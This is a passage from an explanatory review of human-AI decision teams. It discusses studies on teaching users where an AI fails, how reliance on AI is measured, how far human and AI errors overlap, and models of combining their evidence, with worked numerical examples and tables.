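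The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked at blurred photographs of roads and said whether there was a traffic light, while the AI drew a box around any light it detected. In the other, people answered four-option exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation.

| Share of answers that were right | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
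|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On the traffic-light task, people who had the lessons scored 5.4 percentage points higher than people who used the AI without them. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 5.2%.) People and the AI were about equally accurate alone, and after the lessons they scored almost four points higher together than either did alone. This is possible only if they erred on partly different photographs, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

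It is less clear what people learned from the lessons. One description was of "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which would fit most photographs taken from a car. People also practised with feedback and looked through galleries of examples, so they may have picked up something that the descriptions left out. After the lessons, they pressed the button to take the AI's answer on 25.5% of photographs, compared with 16.5% without lessons. Some of the gain may therefore have come from accepting good answers rather than rejecting bad ones.

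Practice may also have contributed. Another group, whose simpler lessons gave practice and feedback on cases picked by a different algorithm, scored 80.4%. This was not significantly better than having no lessons, and the researchers take this as a sign that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the gain. But with standard errors of about 1.4 points on each score, 80.4% is not clearly worse than 82.6% either. If practice made people better at reading blurred photographs, the lessons improved their own judgement of the photographs as well as their knowledge of where the AI fails.

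On the exam questions, the lessons had no measurable effect. Mozannar and colleagues point to the gap of 20 percentage points in accuracy between people and the AI. A person who is right 53% of the time on average can gain from overriding the AI only in subjects where it does unusually badly and she doesn't. The researchers also think that the AI's explanations, which everyone saw, gave even people without lessons some warning about particular questions. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes wrote that it could not answer, for instance because the question did not specify which president it was about.

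The paper's figures also suggest that the lessons may have barely changed what people did. Participants pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 40.0% of questions without lessons and on 40.6% after them. They may have used it on different questions, or they may have carried on as before. Given the reported standard errors, the true effect of the lessons could be anywhere from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about four.

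Another group had no lessons but saw recommendations to use or ignore the AI as they answered. They used the AI's answer less often (on 34.2% of questions), took about six seconds longer per question and got only 69.8% right. This is consistent with people replacing good AI answers with worse ones of their own. But the drop in accuracy was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

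The relative strength of people and AI seems to matter beyond this experiment. In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone when people were better than the AI, and tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A large overall gap in the AI's favour is therefore a bad sign for a team. But someone who is much weaker than the AI across an exam may still be stronger in one subject, so the overall gap does not settle what happens in a particular region where the AI fails.

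### Predicting a failure and answering correctly

Stringham and colleagues used a prediction test instead of measuring team accuracy. For each exam question, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. After the lessons, scores rose by an average of 0.88 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a large effect.

A person may be able to predict an AI's failures but not answer correctly, or the reverse. For example, one participant may rightly decline to use the AI on a statistics question and then choose a wrong answer herself. Another may also know that the AI is unreliable on statistics but accept its answer because she has even less idea. Stringham and colleagues cite such deference as a reason successful teaching need not raise team accuracy. In a study that records only final answers, the second participant would look the same as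 someone who had learned nothing.

Their own result is less certain than the effect size suggests. The study had no control group to show how much people would have improved by answering the same 20 questions twice without a lesson. The researchers recruited doctoral students and their friends after many crowdworkers in a pilot gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. The students and their friends may learn from such lessons more readily than most users would.

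A more serious doubt is that Stringham and colleagues appear to have marked the responses against the guidelines they had taught, not according to whether the AI got each question wrong. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the guidelines, and the right response to those was apparently "uncertain". The average score on these five questions rose from 0% to 63%, which alone would add about 16 percentage points to the average over all 20. The total improvement was 11 points for participants with graduate training in computer science and 20 points for the others. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning when no guideline applied, which is a useful skill but different from predicting failures.

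The scoring also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about the flat exam result. Stringham and colleagues suspect that the lessons in the earlier study were partly wrong, and they tested the method that produced them. They took mathematics and health subjects on which GPT-3.5-turbo often failed and checked how well several methods could describe those subjects from the questions. Another language model scored each description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method that Mozannar and colleagues used scored between 2.4 and 3.1. The simpler method of showing a language model the failed questions and asking for a pattern scored about 4.4 on mathematics. Stringham and colleagues warn that descriptions scoring 3 often leave out important details and can mislead.

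If the lessons were inaccurate, people could have followed them without becoming more accurate. They would still have scored well in the later experiment, because it rewarded agreement with the lessons. So the two studies don't show that people learned where the AI fails and then couldn't answer the questions themselves. That may well have happened to some extent, given how far behind the AI they were. But inaccurate lessons, helpful explanations and unchanged habits could each have contributed to the results, and neither study can separate their effects.

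### Errors that reliance measures leave out

Researchers often measure appropriate reliance by having a person answer before she sees the AI's answer, then calculating two rates. The first is how often she switches to the AI's answer when she was wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and the AI was wrong.

Neither rate includes cases where the person and the AI were both wrong, which is sensible because neither answer would be the right choice. But where people and the AI find the same cases hard, this leaves out most of the AI's errors. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, a measure of how often people kept their own right answers would have covered only about 37% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, because the human answer was also wrong on the rest.

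Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in a failure region, and a user's first answer is right on 20 of those cases. Before a lesson, she keeps her own answer on 10 of the 20. After it, she keeps 18. Her rate of appropriate self-reliance rises from 50% to 90%, but she still gets at least 80 of the 100 cases wrong if she only chooses between her own first answer and the AI's. The rate also becomes less reliable as the overlap between her errors and the AI's grows. If she had been right on only five of the 100 cases, each decision on those five would have moved the rate by 20 percentage points.

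Other measures, such as the one Bo and colleagues used, count every rejection of a wrong answer as a success. The same user would get a perfect score on such a measure by rejecting all 100 wrong answers, even though only 20 of her replacements were right.

Both kinds of measure can be useful for studying how people respond to advice. A hospital that wants to know whether training will reduce misdiagnoses also needs to know how many cases the doctor and the AI both get wrong, because choosing better between their answers cannot fix those.

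### How accurate people are where the AI fails

People's accuracy in the failure region without the AI is the most informative figure for interpreting these experiments. Cabrera and colleagues measured it by having some participants work alone on cases from the same regions as everyone else. Only that group's results could show that people were better at labelling woodpeckers without the AI's answers. Zhang and colleagues could make a similar comparison because they knew how accurate people and the AI were at each level of confidence.

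Mozannar and colleagues came close to measuring how accurate people are on their own where the AI errs. They collected people's unaided answers for 400 traffic-light photographs and trained a model on those answers to estimate how people would have answered the rest. They used these estimates to choose the lessons, but the paper reports unaided human accuracy only for each task as a whole. Stringham and colleagues could not measure human accuracy because they did not ask for answers. In the assembly-line game, people had no skill of their own to measure.

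An experiment could test recognition and correction separately by combining the exam questions with something like Marvin's button. Half the participants would get lessons about the AI's failures. Within each half, some people would have to rely on their own answers when they distrusted the AI, while others could pay a small price for the correct one. If the lessons improved results only for people with the button, participants could probably recognise the AI's errors but not correct them alone. If the lessons did not help even those with the button, the problem would arise before correction, either in the lessons or in people's willingness to act on them.

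The choice of participants would also matter. Like most of these researchers, Cabrera and colleagues used crowdworkers with little training in the task, and they note that doctors or lawyers might notice more of an AI's failures. Professionals may also be better at correcting them, but studies would have to measure this on the cases the AI gets wrong, since a radiologist's accuracy on ordinary scans is weak evidence of her accuracy on difficult ones.

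## Why people and AI systems find the same cases hard

Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right on only 40% of a certain kind of scan. These figures don't show whether they fail on the same scans. If they fail on mostly different scans, one is often right when the other is wrong, so the doctor could gain a lot by knowing whose answer to take. She gains nothing by choosing between their answers if both fail on the same scans.

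### Counting the cases both get wrong

Take the 200 questions in R again, and let the user and the AI each get 40% of them right. If their errors are independent, the user is no more likely to fail on a question because the AI did. Multiplying their chances then gives this split:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User right | 32 (16%) | 48 (24%) | 80 |
| User wrong | 48 (24%) | 72 (36%) | 120 |
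| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

*Error correlation* measures how far the share of cases that both get wrong, B, departs from what chance would give. If the user's error rate is *u* and the AI's is *v*, then

> r = (B − uv) / √[u(1 − u) × v(1 − v)]

The errors are independent when r is 0 and fall on exactly the same cases when r is 1. In R, where both error rates are 60%, B equals 0.36 + 0.24r.

| Error correlation in R | Both wrong | Share of the AI's errors that the user also makes | Score of a perfect chooser |
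|---|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | 20% | 33% | 80% |
| 0 | 36% | 60% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 80% | 52% |
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 40% |

A perfect chooser takes the right answer whenever the user or the AI has it. (The correlation can't go below −0.67 here, because two judges who are each wrong 60% of the time must both be wrong at least 20% of the time.)

A perfect chooser would pick the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it. Real users do worse, and sometimes nothing could help them improve. If two people independently guess coin tosses, at least one of them is right 75% of the time, but nobody can use their guesses to call more than half the tosses correctly on average.

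A correlation across a whole set of cases can also mislead. In the thousand-question example, suppose the user is exactly as accurate as the AI, at 95% outside R and 40% inside it, and their errors are independent within each part. They would both be wrong on about 2 questions outside R and 72 inside, or 74 in all. Each is 84% accurate overall, so if their errors were independent across the whole set, they would both be wrong on only about 26. The correlation between their errors is 0.36, entirely because both are weak in R.

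Shi and colleagues compared Sonnet with human raters, and their results give a correlation of about 0.39. This could mean that people and Sonnet tend to fail on the same questions within each topic, or only that both find some topics harder than others. A user deciding what to do in one failure region needs to know the correlation within that region.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in a paper that shares its main title, *Beyond accuracy*, with the one by Bansal and colleagues, measure overlap with a statistic they call *error consistency*. They start with the share of cases on which two judges are either both right or both wrong. Two judges who are each 95% accurate will match in this way on 90.5% of cases by chance, so the raw share means little. If *p* and *q* are the two accuracies, the share to expect by chance is

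> expected = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and error consistency is

> κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, applied to whether each answer is right. When the two raters are equally accurate, it equals the error correlation. In the 0.5 row above, the user and the AI are both right or both wrong on 76% of questions, compared with 52% expected by chance, so κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

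The most important figure for a user is the share of the AI's errors that she gets right, and κ can hide it when her accuracy differs from the AI's. Suppose she is 80% accurate in some region, the AI is 40% accurate, and their errors overlap as much as possible. Then κ is only 0.29, and she makes a third of the AI's errors. If the accuracies are swapped, κ is still 0.29, but she makes every error the AI makes and can't correct any of them. Researchers who report κ should therefore also report the share of the AI's errors that people get right.

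Small samples also make it hard to measure how strongly errors are correlated. With 50 cases from a failure region, two equally accurate judges whose errors are independent could easily show a correlation anywhere between about −0.28 and 0.28 by chance.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen image-recognition networks and found little overlap in their errors. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard network's error consistency with people was 0.068, compared with 0.331 between people. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs did not err more like people on these pictures, although they did on silhouettes. The networks are old and the pictures deliberately strange, but the result shows that a person and a machine can both struggle with a task but fail on largely different cases.

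### What a team could gain

*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) defines a team's *complementarity potential* as the errors that its better member makes alone, and divides these into two parts. The *inherent* part is the errors that the weaker member could correct with an answer it already has. The *collaborative* part is the cases that both get wrong, which the team can solve only by reaching an answer that neither had.

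In the paper's example, the AI gets 13 of 25 cases wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on five. The potential for improvement is the AI's 13 errors. Eight of these are inherent potential, because the person gets those cases right, and five are collaborative potential, because both get them wrong. If the pair makes nine errors together, it has removed four of the 13, or 31% of the potential.

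The example favors the team more than most real data do. The person is right on eight of the 13 cases that the AI gets wrong but only two of the 12 that it gets right, which gives an error correlation of about −0.46. If the errors were independent, the same accuracies would leave about eight cases that both get wrong and only five that the person could correct. Shi and colleagues found a positive correlation.

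More overlap doesn't change the total potential, but it moves cases from the inherent part to the collaborative part, where they are harder to solve. In R, the potential is always 120 questions, of which 48 are inherent at a correlation of zero and 24 at 0.5.

Hemmer and colleagues describe how a pair might solve a case that both got wrong. A radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and the AI finds no cancer, but by combining what the AI found in the image with what she knows of the patient's history, they correctly diagnose a benign tumour. However, the collaborative part counts every case that both get wrong, including any that nobody could solve from the information at hand. On yes-or-no questions, if both are wrong, they have given the same answer, so they have no disagreement to prompt a second look.

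### Causes and remedies

Some cases lack the information needed to solve them. A photograph taken from behind may not show the marking that separates two species of wren. A birdwatcher and an AI might then guess differently, or they might both name the more common species and both be wrong whenever the bird is the rarer one. An ornithologist could not do better with the same photograph. Only new evidence can improve the answer, and without it, it may be sensible to abstain.

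Other cases are hard because people dispute the correct answer. People may disagree about whether a mixed book review is positive, so the person and the AI may both be marked wrong for a defensible answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* used only unambiguous reviews for this reason. More skill won't settle such a case. The people in charge can agree on a clearer definition or give someone the authority to decide, though this would settle the answer without making it more accurate.

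People and AI systems can also be misled by the same cue. In one book review from that experiment, the AI mistook a negative verdict for a positive one. The researchers point out that a reader who stopped after the favourable opening could miss the negative ending too. The information needed is in the review, so a warning can help if it identifies the cue. For example, "Read the last sentence before you decide" gives the user a way to find the right answer, unlike "the AI is often wrong about mixed reviews".

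Errors that an AI learned from people are harder for a user to fix. If the radiologists who labelled its training scans missed a type of fracture, the AI will probably miss it too. If the same radiologists labelled the test scans, the developer will count the AI's misses as correct answers and never discover the failure region. The remedy is to train and test the system on more reliable labels, such as ones based on what surgeons later found. A user can't do this herself, and a colleague with the same training as the original radiologists may repeat their mistake.

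Finally, the user may lack a skill that other people have. The birdwatcher can't tell the wrens apart because she never learned to, and the AI can't because it saw too few of them in training. Escalation works well here, because an ornithologist can identify the bird from the same photograph.

A developer can narrow down why a case is hard by giving experts the same material that the user and the AI had. If the experts do well, the user lacks a skill or has missed a cue, and teaching or escalation may help. If they do no better than the user, information is probably missing. If they are all confident but disagree, the answer may be in dispute. Experts who agree can still share a mistake, so the developer also needs to check the answer independently.

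### Whether people know something the AI does not

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) provides a way to test whether people's judgments add information. Two patients may have identical chest X-rays even though only one has a partly collapsed lung. An algorithm that uses only the X-rays has to give both patients the same prediction. If a physician can tell such patients apart better than chance, she must have information that the X-rays lack, perhaps from examining the patients.

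Identical X-rays are rare, so the researchers use groups of cases that are alike for the purpose of prediction. They choose a class of models, such as one type of neural network, and divide the cases into groups within which every model in the class can at best barely predict the outcome. Then they check whether the physician's predictions vary with the outcome inside each group, meaning that the covariance between the two differs from zero.

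If a physician's prediction covaries with the outcome in a group of patients where the models can predict little, a simple formula based on her prediction will beat every model in the class on that group. The formula's average squared error is lower by at least four times the square of that covariance, minus a small allowance for whatever the models can still predict. Suppose half the patients in the group have the condition, and the physician diagnoses it in half of them and is right 60% of the time. The covariance is 0.05, so the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.24. If she is right 80% of the time, it falls to 0.16.

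The test would also detect a physician who was right only 20% of the time, and a developer could make use of her answers by reversing them. But if a physician's answers have zero covariance with the outcome in that group, a developer has no reason to let her override the AI there on her own judgment.

On the X-ray task, human judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, even though the physicians did not outperform the algorithms on average. Alur and colleagues could identify these patients in advance, so a hospital could ask for a physician's judgment only where it helps.

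A positive result may mean that the physician has extra information, or only that she uses the X-ray in a way the chosen models can't. A negative result applies only to the people who made the predictions and the information they had. A specialist, or the same physician after another scan, might do better.

### Amazon book reviews

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* offers some evidence that overlapping errors limit what a human-AI team can gain. The researchers selected cases so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. On beer reviews, seeing the AI's answers and confidence scores raised people's accuracy from 82% to 89%. In relative terms, accuracy rose by 20.1% on the LSAT questions but by only 2.2% on Amazon book reviews. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the AI's errors correlating "much more strongly" with people's on the book reviews.

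The comparison with the LSAT is not entirely fair because people had much less room to improve on the book reviews. They were about 85% accurate on the book reviews in a pilot study and 67% accurate on the LSAT questions. The beer reviews are a better comparison because people and the AI did about as well on them as on the books. But the AI made only eight errors on each set of 50 reviews, too few to say much about how its errors overlapped with people's. The paper gives no correlation coefficient.

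It also reports that most people correctly judged most of the eight book reviews that the AI got wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a strong overlap between human and AI errors. The clearer problem was that the AI was seldom right about reviews that people found difficult, so it could rarely help them. In a sample of participants' comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. They may have sensibly ignored it after learning that it didn't help, or they may have missed some help it could have given.

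### Forecasts by people and language models

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* explains why overlap matters more when a user doesn't know how good the AI is. The paper models a person who has her own estimate of some quantity and sees the AI's as well. If she knew exactly how both estimates related to the truth, any new information in the AI's estimate would help her. Usually she can assume only that the AI is at least somewhat informative. After a rescaling of her estimate, she can be sure that giving the AI's estimate some weight will improve on hers only if

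> γ < δ × (share of the variation in her estimate that is noise)

where γ is the largest covariance between their errors that she considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth. Suppose δ is 0.5. If 40% of the variation in her estimate is noise, γ has to be below 0.2. If only 10% is noise, it has to be below 0.05. The better her own judgment, the less overlap she can tolerate. If their errors are independent or negatively correlated, she is certain to gain.

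The researchers then measured the correlation between human and model errors. It was 0.963 for experts and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 181 ForecastBench questions about future events. It was 0.216 for people and the smaller GPT-5-mini on predictions of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments.

These figures are not comparable with the correlations in the table for R, which are based on whether each answer is right. In forecasting, the error is the signed difference between the forecast and the outcome. If two forecasters always say 50%, their errors have a correlation of 1, because they always miss by the same amount in the same direction. When events are hard to predict, much of the correlation can come from the events.

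The ForecastBench correlation may also be inflated, because of something about the questions or how the researchers matched forecasts with outcomes. The experts' average squared error was 0.514 and GPT-5's was 0.451. These are surprisingly poor if forecasts and outcomes run from 0 to 1, as probabilities usually do, since answering 50% to every question would give an error of at most 0.25. When the researchers told GPT-5 to give an "unreasonable" forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, its error fell to 0.216.

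The researchers also tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the instructions, such as by telling the models to correct for likely human mistakes or to reason differently from a human forecaster. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and task made the correlation negative. With the contrarian instruction on the survey experiments, it fell to −0.338. In that case, combining the model's predictions with people's reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of people's predictions alone. The researchers conclude that developers may need to train models to provide information that people lack.

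A developer who measures the overlap on one topic can't safely assume it holds for another. The researchers used all but one topic to fit a formula for combining human and model predictions, then tested it on the remaining topic. On studies of attitudes to immigration, its squared error was about six times that of a formula fitted to that topic. On several other topics, it did about as well as the topic-specific formula, or better.

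### Whether better models still share people's errors

A stronger model makes fewer errors, but those that remain could be on the cases people find hardest. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were right. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 17.8% of the puzzles where all three judgments were wrong and 46.8% of those where all three were right. But OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles where all three were wrong. The researchers examined these puzzles but found no single reason for its success.

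A strong model may solve a puzzle that people can't, and a user who is stuck on one is usually better off accepting GPT-5.6 Sol's answer. But she can't infer from this how often she could correct the model. Suppose people miss 100 puzzles out of 1,000, and a model fails on 28 of those and on 9 of the other 900. The model solves 72 of the 100 that people miss, yet people could correct only 9 of its 37 errors. The share of the model's errors that people can correct may stay small or shrink as the model improves.

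Language models also seem to have weaknesses that people don't share to the same degree. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on Japanese quiz questions. The models struggled more than people when Wikipedia had no entry for the answer, and they also had difficulty with numerical answers. A quiz player who knew this would have a better chance of correcting the model on those questions than on most others. The near-absence of overlap on the Hidden Agenda dataset is further evidence that models and people have different weaknesses.

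Current models seem poor at predicting which cases users will find hard, so they may not be able to warn users about them. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that GPT-5's estimates of how hard test questions were correlated at only 0.34 with their difficulty for students, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), the newer GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of questions from a reading and writing test. Both studies concern models' estimates of difficulty, and a model that misjudges what people find hard could still fail on the same questions as they do.

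## What two weak judgments can achieve together

A real user can't match the perfect chooser, but she can weigh the evidence behind her own answer and the AI's. If she slightly favours one wren and the AI strongly favours the other, she can go with the AI, and she can keep her own answer when she has the stronger preference. A user who is weak in the failure region might gain something this way, even if neither she nor the AI is very accurate alone.

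### Evidence as a set of cues

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this for yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each judge has some *cues*, which are separate pieces of evidence such as the shape of a bird's bill. A cue tends to point to the right answer but doesn't always. For each cue, the judge works out how many times more likely the cue would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. The judge then adds up the logarithms of these ratios and says yes if the total is above zero.

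A judge's *capability*, τ, is the number of cues she has multiplied by how informative each one is. Her total leans toward the right answer by τ on average, with a standard deviation of √(2τ). Her chance of being right is therefore

> accuracy = Φ(τ/√(2τ)) = Φ(√(τ/2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. At λ = 0 all the AI's evidence is new to her, and at λ = 1 none of it is.

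Now let the two judges have the same capability and add their totals together. The sum leans toward the right answer by 2τ on average. Its variance would be 4τ if they shared no cues, but shared cues push both totals the same way, which raises it to 4τ(1 + λ). So

> team accuracy = Φ(2τ/√(4τ(1 + λ))) = Φ(√(τ/(1 + λ)))

Nobody can combine the two totals better than this, because equally able judges deserve equal weight.

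### Two judges who are each right 60% of the time

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a τ of about 0.13. For that τ, the formula gives the team accuracies below, and the model also implies how often the judges disagree.

| Overlap | Cases on which they disagree | Share of those the team gets right | Team accuracy | Score of a perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 55% | 61.5% | 76% |
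| 1 | 0% | – | 60% | 60% |

Combining the judgments can help only when the two disagree, since two evidence totals on the same side of zero can't sum to one on the other side. When they disagree, the team takes the answer with more evidence behind it. But neither judge has much evidence, so that answer is right only 58% of the time even if they share no cues. On 200 questions, the team then gets 128 right instead of 120, or 123 if the judges share half their cues.

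Two judges gain more from combining their judgments when each is more accurate alone. If each is 80% accurate and they share no cues, they reach 88% together, because when they disagree, the one with more evidence is right about three times in four. Combining judgments therefore adds least when both judges are weak, which is when a user most wants help.

When a question has more than two options, combining two judges' evidence can also produce a correct answer that neither gave. Suppose the user puts the chances at 45% for a Cactus Wren, 40% for a House Wren and 15% for a Marsh Wren, while the AI puts them at 15%, 40% and 45%. If their evidence is independent and the three species are equally common, combining it makes the House Wren the most likely, at 54%. The user would need to see all the AI's probabilities, though, and many systems show only the top answer.

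### Counting the same evidence twice

People seldom know how much of the AI's evidence they already have. Someone who treats all of it as new counts the shared part twice, a mistake that Kong and colleagues call *correlation neglect*.

If the judges are equally able, this doesn't change which answer she chooses, since she still gives the two totals equal weight, but it does make her too confident. When she and the AI each put the chance of a Cactus Wren at 60%, independent evidence would justify a combined estimate of 69%. If they rely on exactly the same cues, the chance is still 60%, and a user who believes it is 69% may skip a check she would otherwise have made.

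If the AI is weaker than she is, double-counting can also lower her accuracy. Suppose she is deciding between a Cactus Wren and a House Wren. The bill and back together point to a Cactus Wren slightly more strongly than the tail points to a House Wren, so on her own she says Cactus Wren. The AI has detected only the tail cue, so it says House Wren. If she adds its evidence to hers, she counts the tail twice. The tail then outweighs the bill and back, and she switches to House Wren even though the AI gave her no new evidence.

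The harm is small, at least in this model. For a user who gives the AI's evidence the same weight as her own, the most damaging AI has a third of her cues and no others. It lowers a user's accuracy from 60% to 59.4%, and it lowers no user's accuracy by more than about 1.4 percentage points. The loss can be larger if she trusts the AI's evidence more than her own.

### Giving the AI too little weight

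People can also give the AI's evidence too little weight. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 60% of the time and share no cues. If the person gives the AI's evidence a quarter of the weight it deserves, the team is right 62% of the time instead of 64%, losing about half the gain from combining their judgments.

Amin, Yin and Khanna model one possible reason in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026). They assume that when a person is unsure, the probability that she follows the AI equals the share of her confident cases on which it agrees with her. If it contradicts her on 30% of those, she follows it on only 70% of the cases where she is unsure, even if it was right to contradict her. Earlier experiments on trust support the general idea behind this assumption.

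Trusting the AI too little can protect a user who double-counts the cues she shares with it. If she gives the AI's evidence full weight, a weak AI can make her less accurate than she would be alone whenever it shares more than half its cues with her. If she gives it a quarter of that weight, this happens only when the AI shares more than seven-eighths of its cues with her. Teaching such a user to trust the AI more could make her decisions worse.

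### Leaving the decision to one judge

In Kong and colleagues' model, a person who weighed everything correctly would never do worse than she or the AI would alone. For a person who ignores the overlap, there are three possibilities, depending on the overlap and the AI's capability: the team is the most accurate, the person alone is, or the AI alone is. If she gives the AI's evidence full weight, the boundaries are

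> person alone is best when τ(AI) < (2λ − 1) × τ(person)
>
> AI alone is best when τ(AI) > [(1 + √(1 + 8λ))/(4λ)] × τ(person)

For a user who is 60% accurate, these work out as follows:

| Overlap | Person alone is best if the AI's accuracy is | Team is best if it is | AI alone is best if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | any level | – |
| 0.5 | – | below 62.6% | above 62.6% |
| 0.9 | below 59.0% | 59.0% to 60.4% | above 60.4% |

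With heavy overlap, the team outperforms its better member only if the human and the AI are almost equally accurate, and then only slightly. Kong and colleagues suggest that developers withhold the AI's advice when the AI is too weak, show it when the AI is in the middle range, and let the AI decide when it is strong enough. In a failure region where both judges are close to 60% accurate, choosing the right one of these options would change accuracy by only a few percentage points.

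A low overlap doesn't mean that the user has anything to add. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the user also has, so if she has ten cues and the AI has those ten plus ninety others, λ is only 0.1. To judge whether the user can help, a developer also needs to know how many of her cues the AI lacks.

### Exam questions with GPT-4o and Llama

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment by Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) in which 643 crowdworkers answered four-option exam questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Kong and colleagues analysed the part in which each worker answered alone, stated her confidence, saw a response from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. They kept the 2,199 pairs of answers, from 315 workers, in which the AI recommended a definite option.

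The workers answered 61.2% of the questions correctly on their own and 82.4% with the AI. The researchers also simulated better-calibrated trust by applying a rule when the worker and the AI disagreed. The rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and how often the AI got that question right when asked repeatedly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
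| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Workers with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Simulated rule | 87.7% | 78.1% |
| AI errors on which the worker's final answer was right | 51 of about 135 | 74 of about 221 |
| Right AI answers on which the worker's final answer was wrong | 89 of about 1,025 | 66 of about 818 |

The last two rows follow from counts in the paper's appendix. The workers were right on more than a third of the questions that GPT-4o got wrong, but they lost more accuracy by rejecting its right answers than they gained by correcting its wrong ones. The simulated rule recovered 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, partly because it followed GPT-4o on 92% of disagreements, while the workers did so on 70%. The rule was still slightly less accurate than accepting every GPT-4o answer would have been.

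With Llama, the abstract describes the benefit of calibrating trust as almost nothing, but the simulated rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read each response and judge its reasoning, while the rule had only the AI's average accuracy on the question. If so, judging the reasoning helped more than knowing how often the AI was right.

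The paper estimates that workers gave the AI's evidence 28.5% of the weight an ideal person would have given it. This probably overstates how irrational they were. The researchers measured the strength of that evidence by the AI's accuracy across up to 50 attempts at each question. On most questions the AI was either always right or always wrong, so an ideal person who knew that record would have followed or dismissed its answer with near certainty. The workers saw only a single response, so they had good reason to be more cautious.

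The data are less informative about overlap. One method estimated it at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, while another estimated 0.48 and 0.37, so the methods differ on which model had the higher overlap. They also gave different results for how far the workers allowed for shared evidence. By the first method, which the researchers prefer, overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. All these estimates cover whole subjects, and overlap could be higher on the questions the AI tends to get wrong.

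### When one judge is stronger

So far the losses have come from people weighing evidence badly. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, derive a limit that applies even when software combines the judgments as well as possible. Here the overlap takes the form of a correlation between the strengths of the two judges' evidence. More correlation lowers the pair's accuracy as long as the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker judge's ability to the stronger's. Once it equals that ratio, the weaker judge adds nothing. (Beyond it, the best rule gives the weaker judge a negative weight, which few users would think of doing.)

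On yes-or-no questions, a judge's ability on this scale is proportional to the value of *x* for which Φ(*x*) equals her accuracy. That makes it possible to work out when a user who is 60% accurate stops being of any help to a stronger AI:

- if the AI is 65% accurate, at a correlation of 0.66;
- if it is 70% accurate, at 0.48;
- if it is 80% accurate, at 0.30.

These figures are not comparable with the error correlations in the previous section. If two judges are each right 60% of the time and their evidence has a correlation of 0.5, their errors have a correlation of only about 0.33.

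Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) go further in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, a preprint claiming that above a certain error correlation, no rule based on the judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge. The theorem needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the paper states that every such rule then does strictly worse than the better judge, but also that always following the better judge does equally well.

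Steyvers and colleagues tested their own model on 4,800 distorted images, each showing one of 16 kinds of object. They collected about 29,000 classifications from 145 people, who rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They also trained five image-recognition networks to varying degrees on the distorted images. With light distortion, the correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people. A network could therefore be a better partner for a person than another person, even if it was less accurate than either of them.

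Pairing a person with a network worked only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy. If one was much more accurate than the other, the mixed pair did worse than two people or two networks. Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that the mixed pair beats both of those pairs, rather than each of its own members alone. According to their model, the range would be wider if the person's and the network's evidence were uncorrelated, but still limited.

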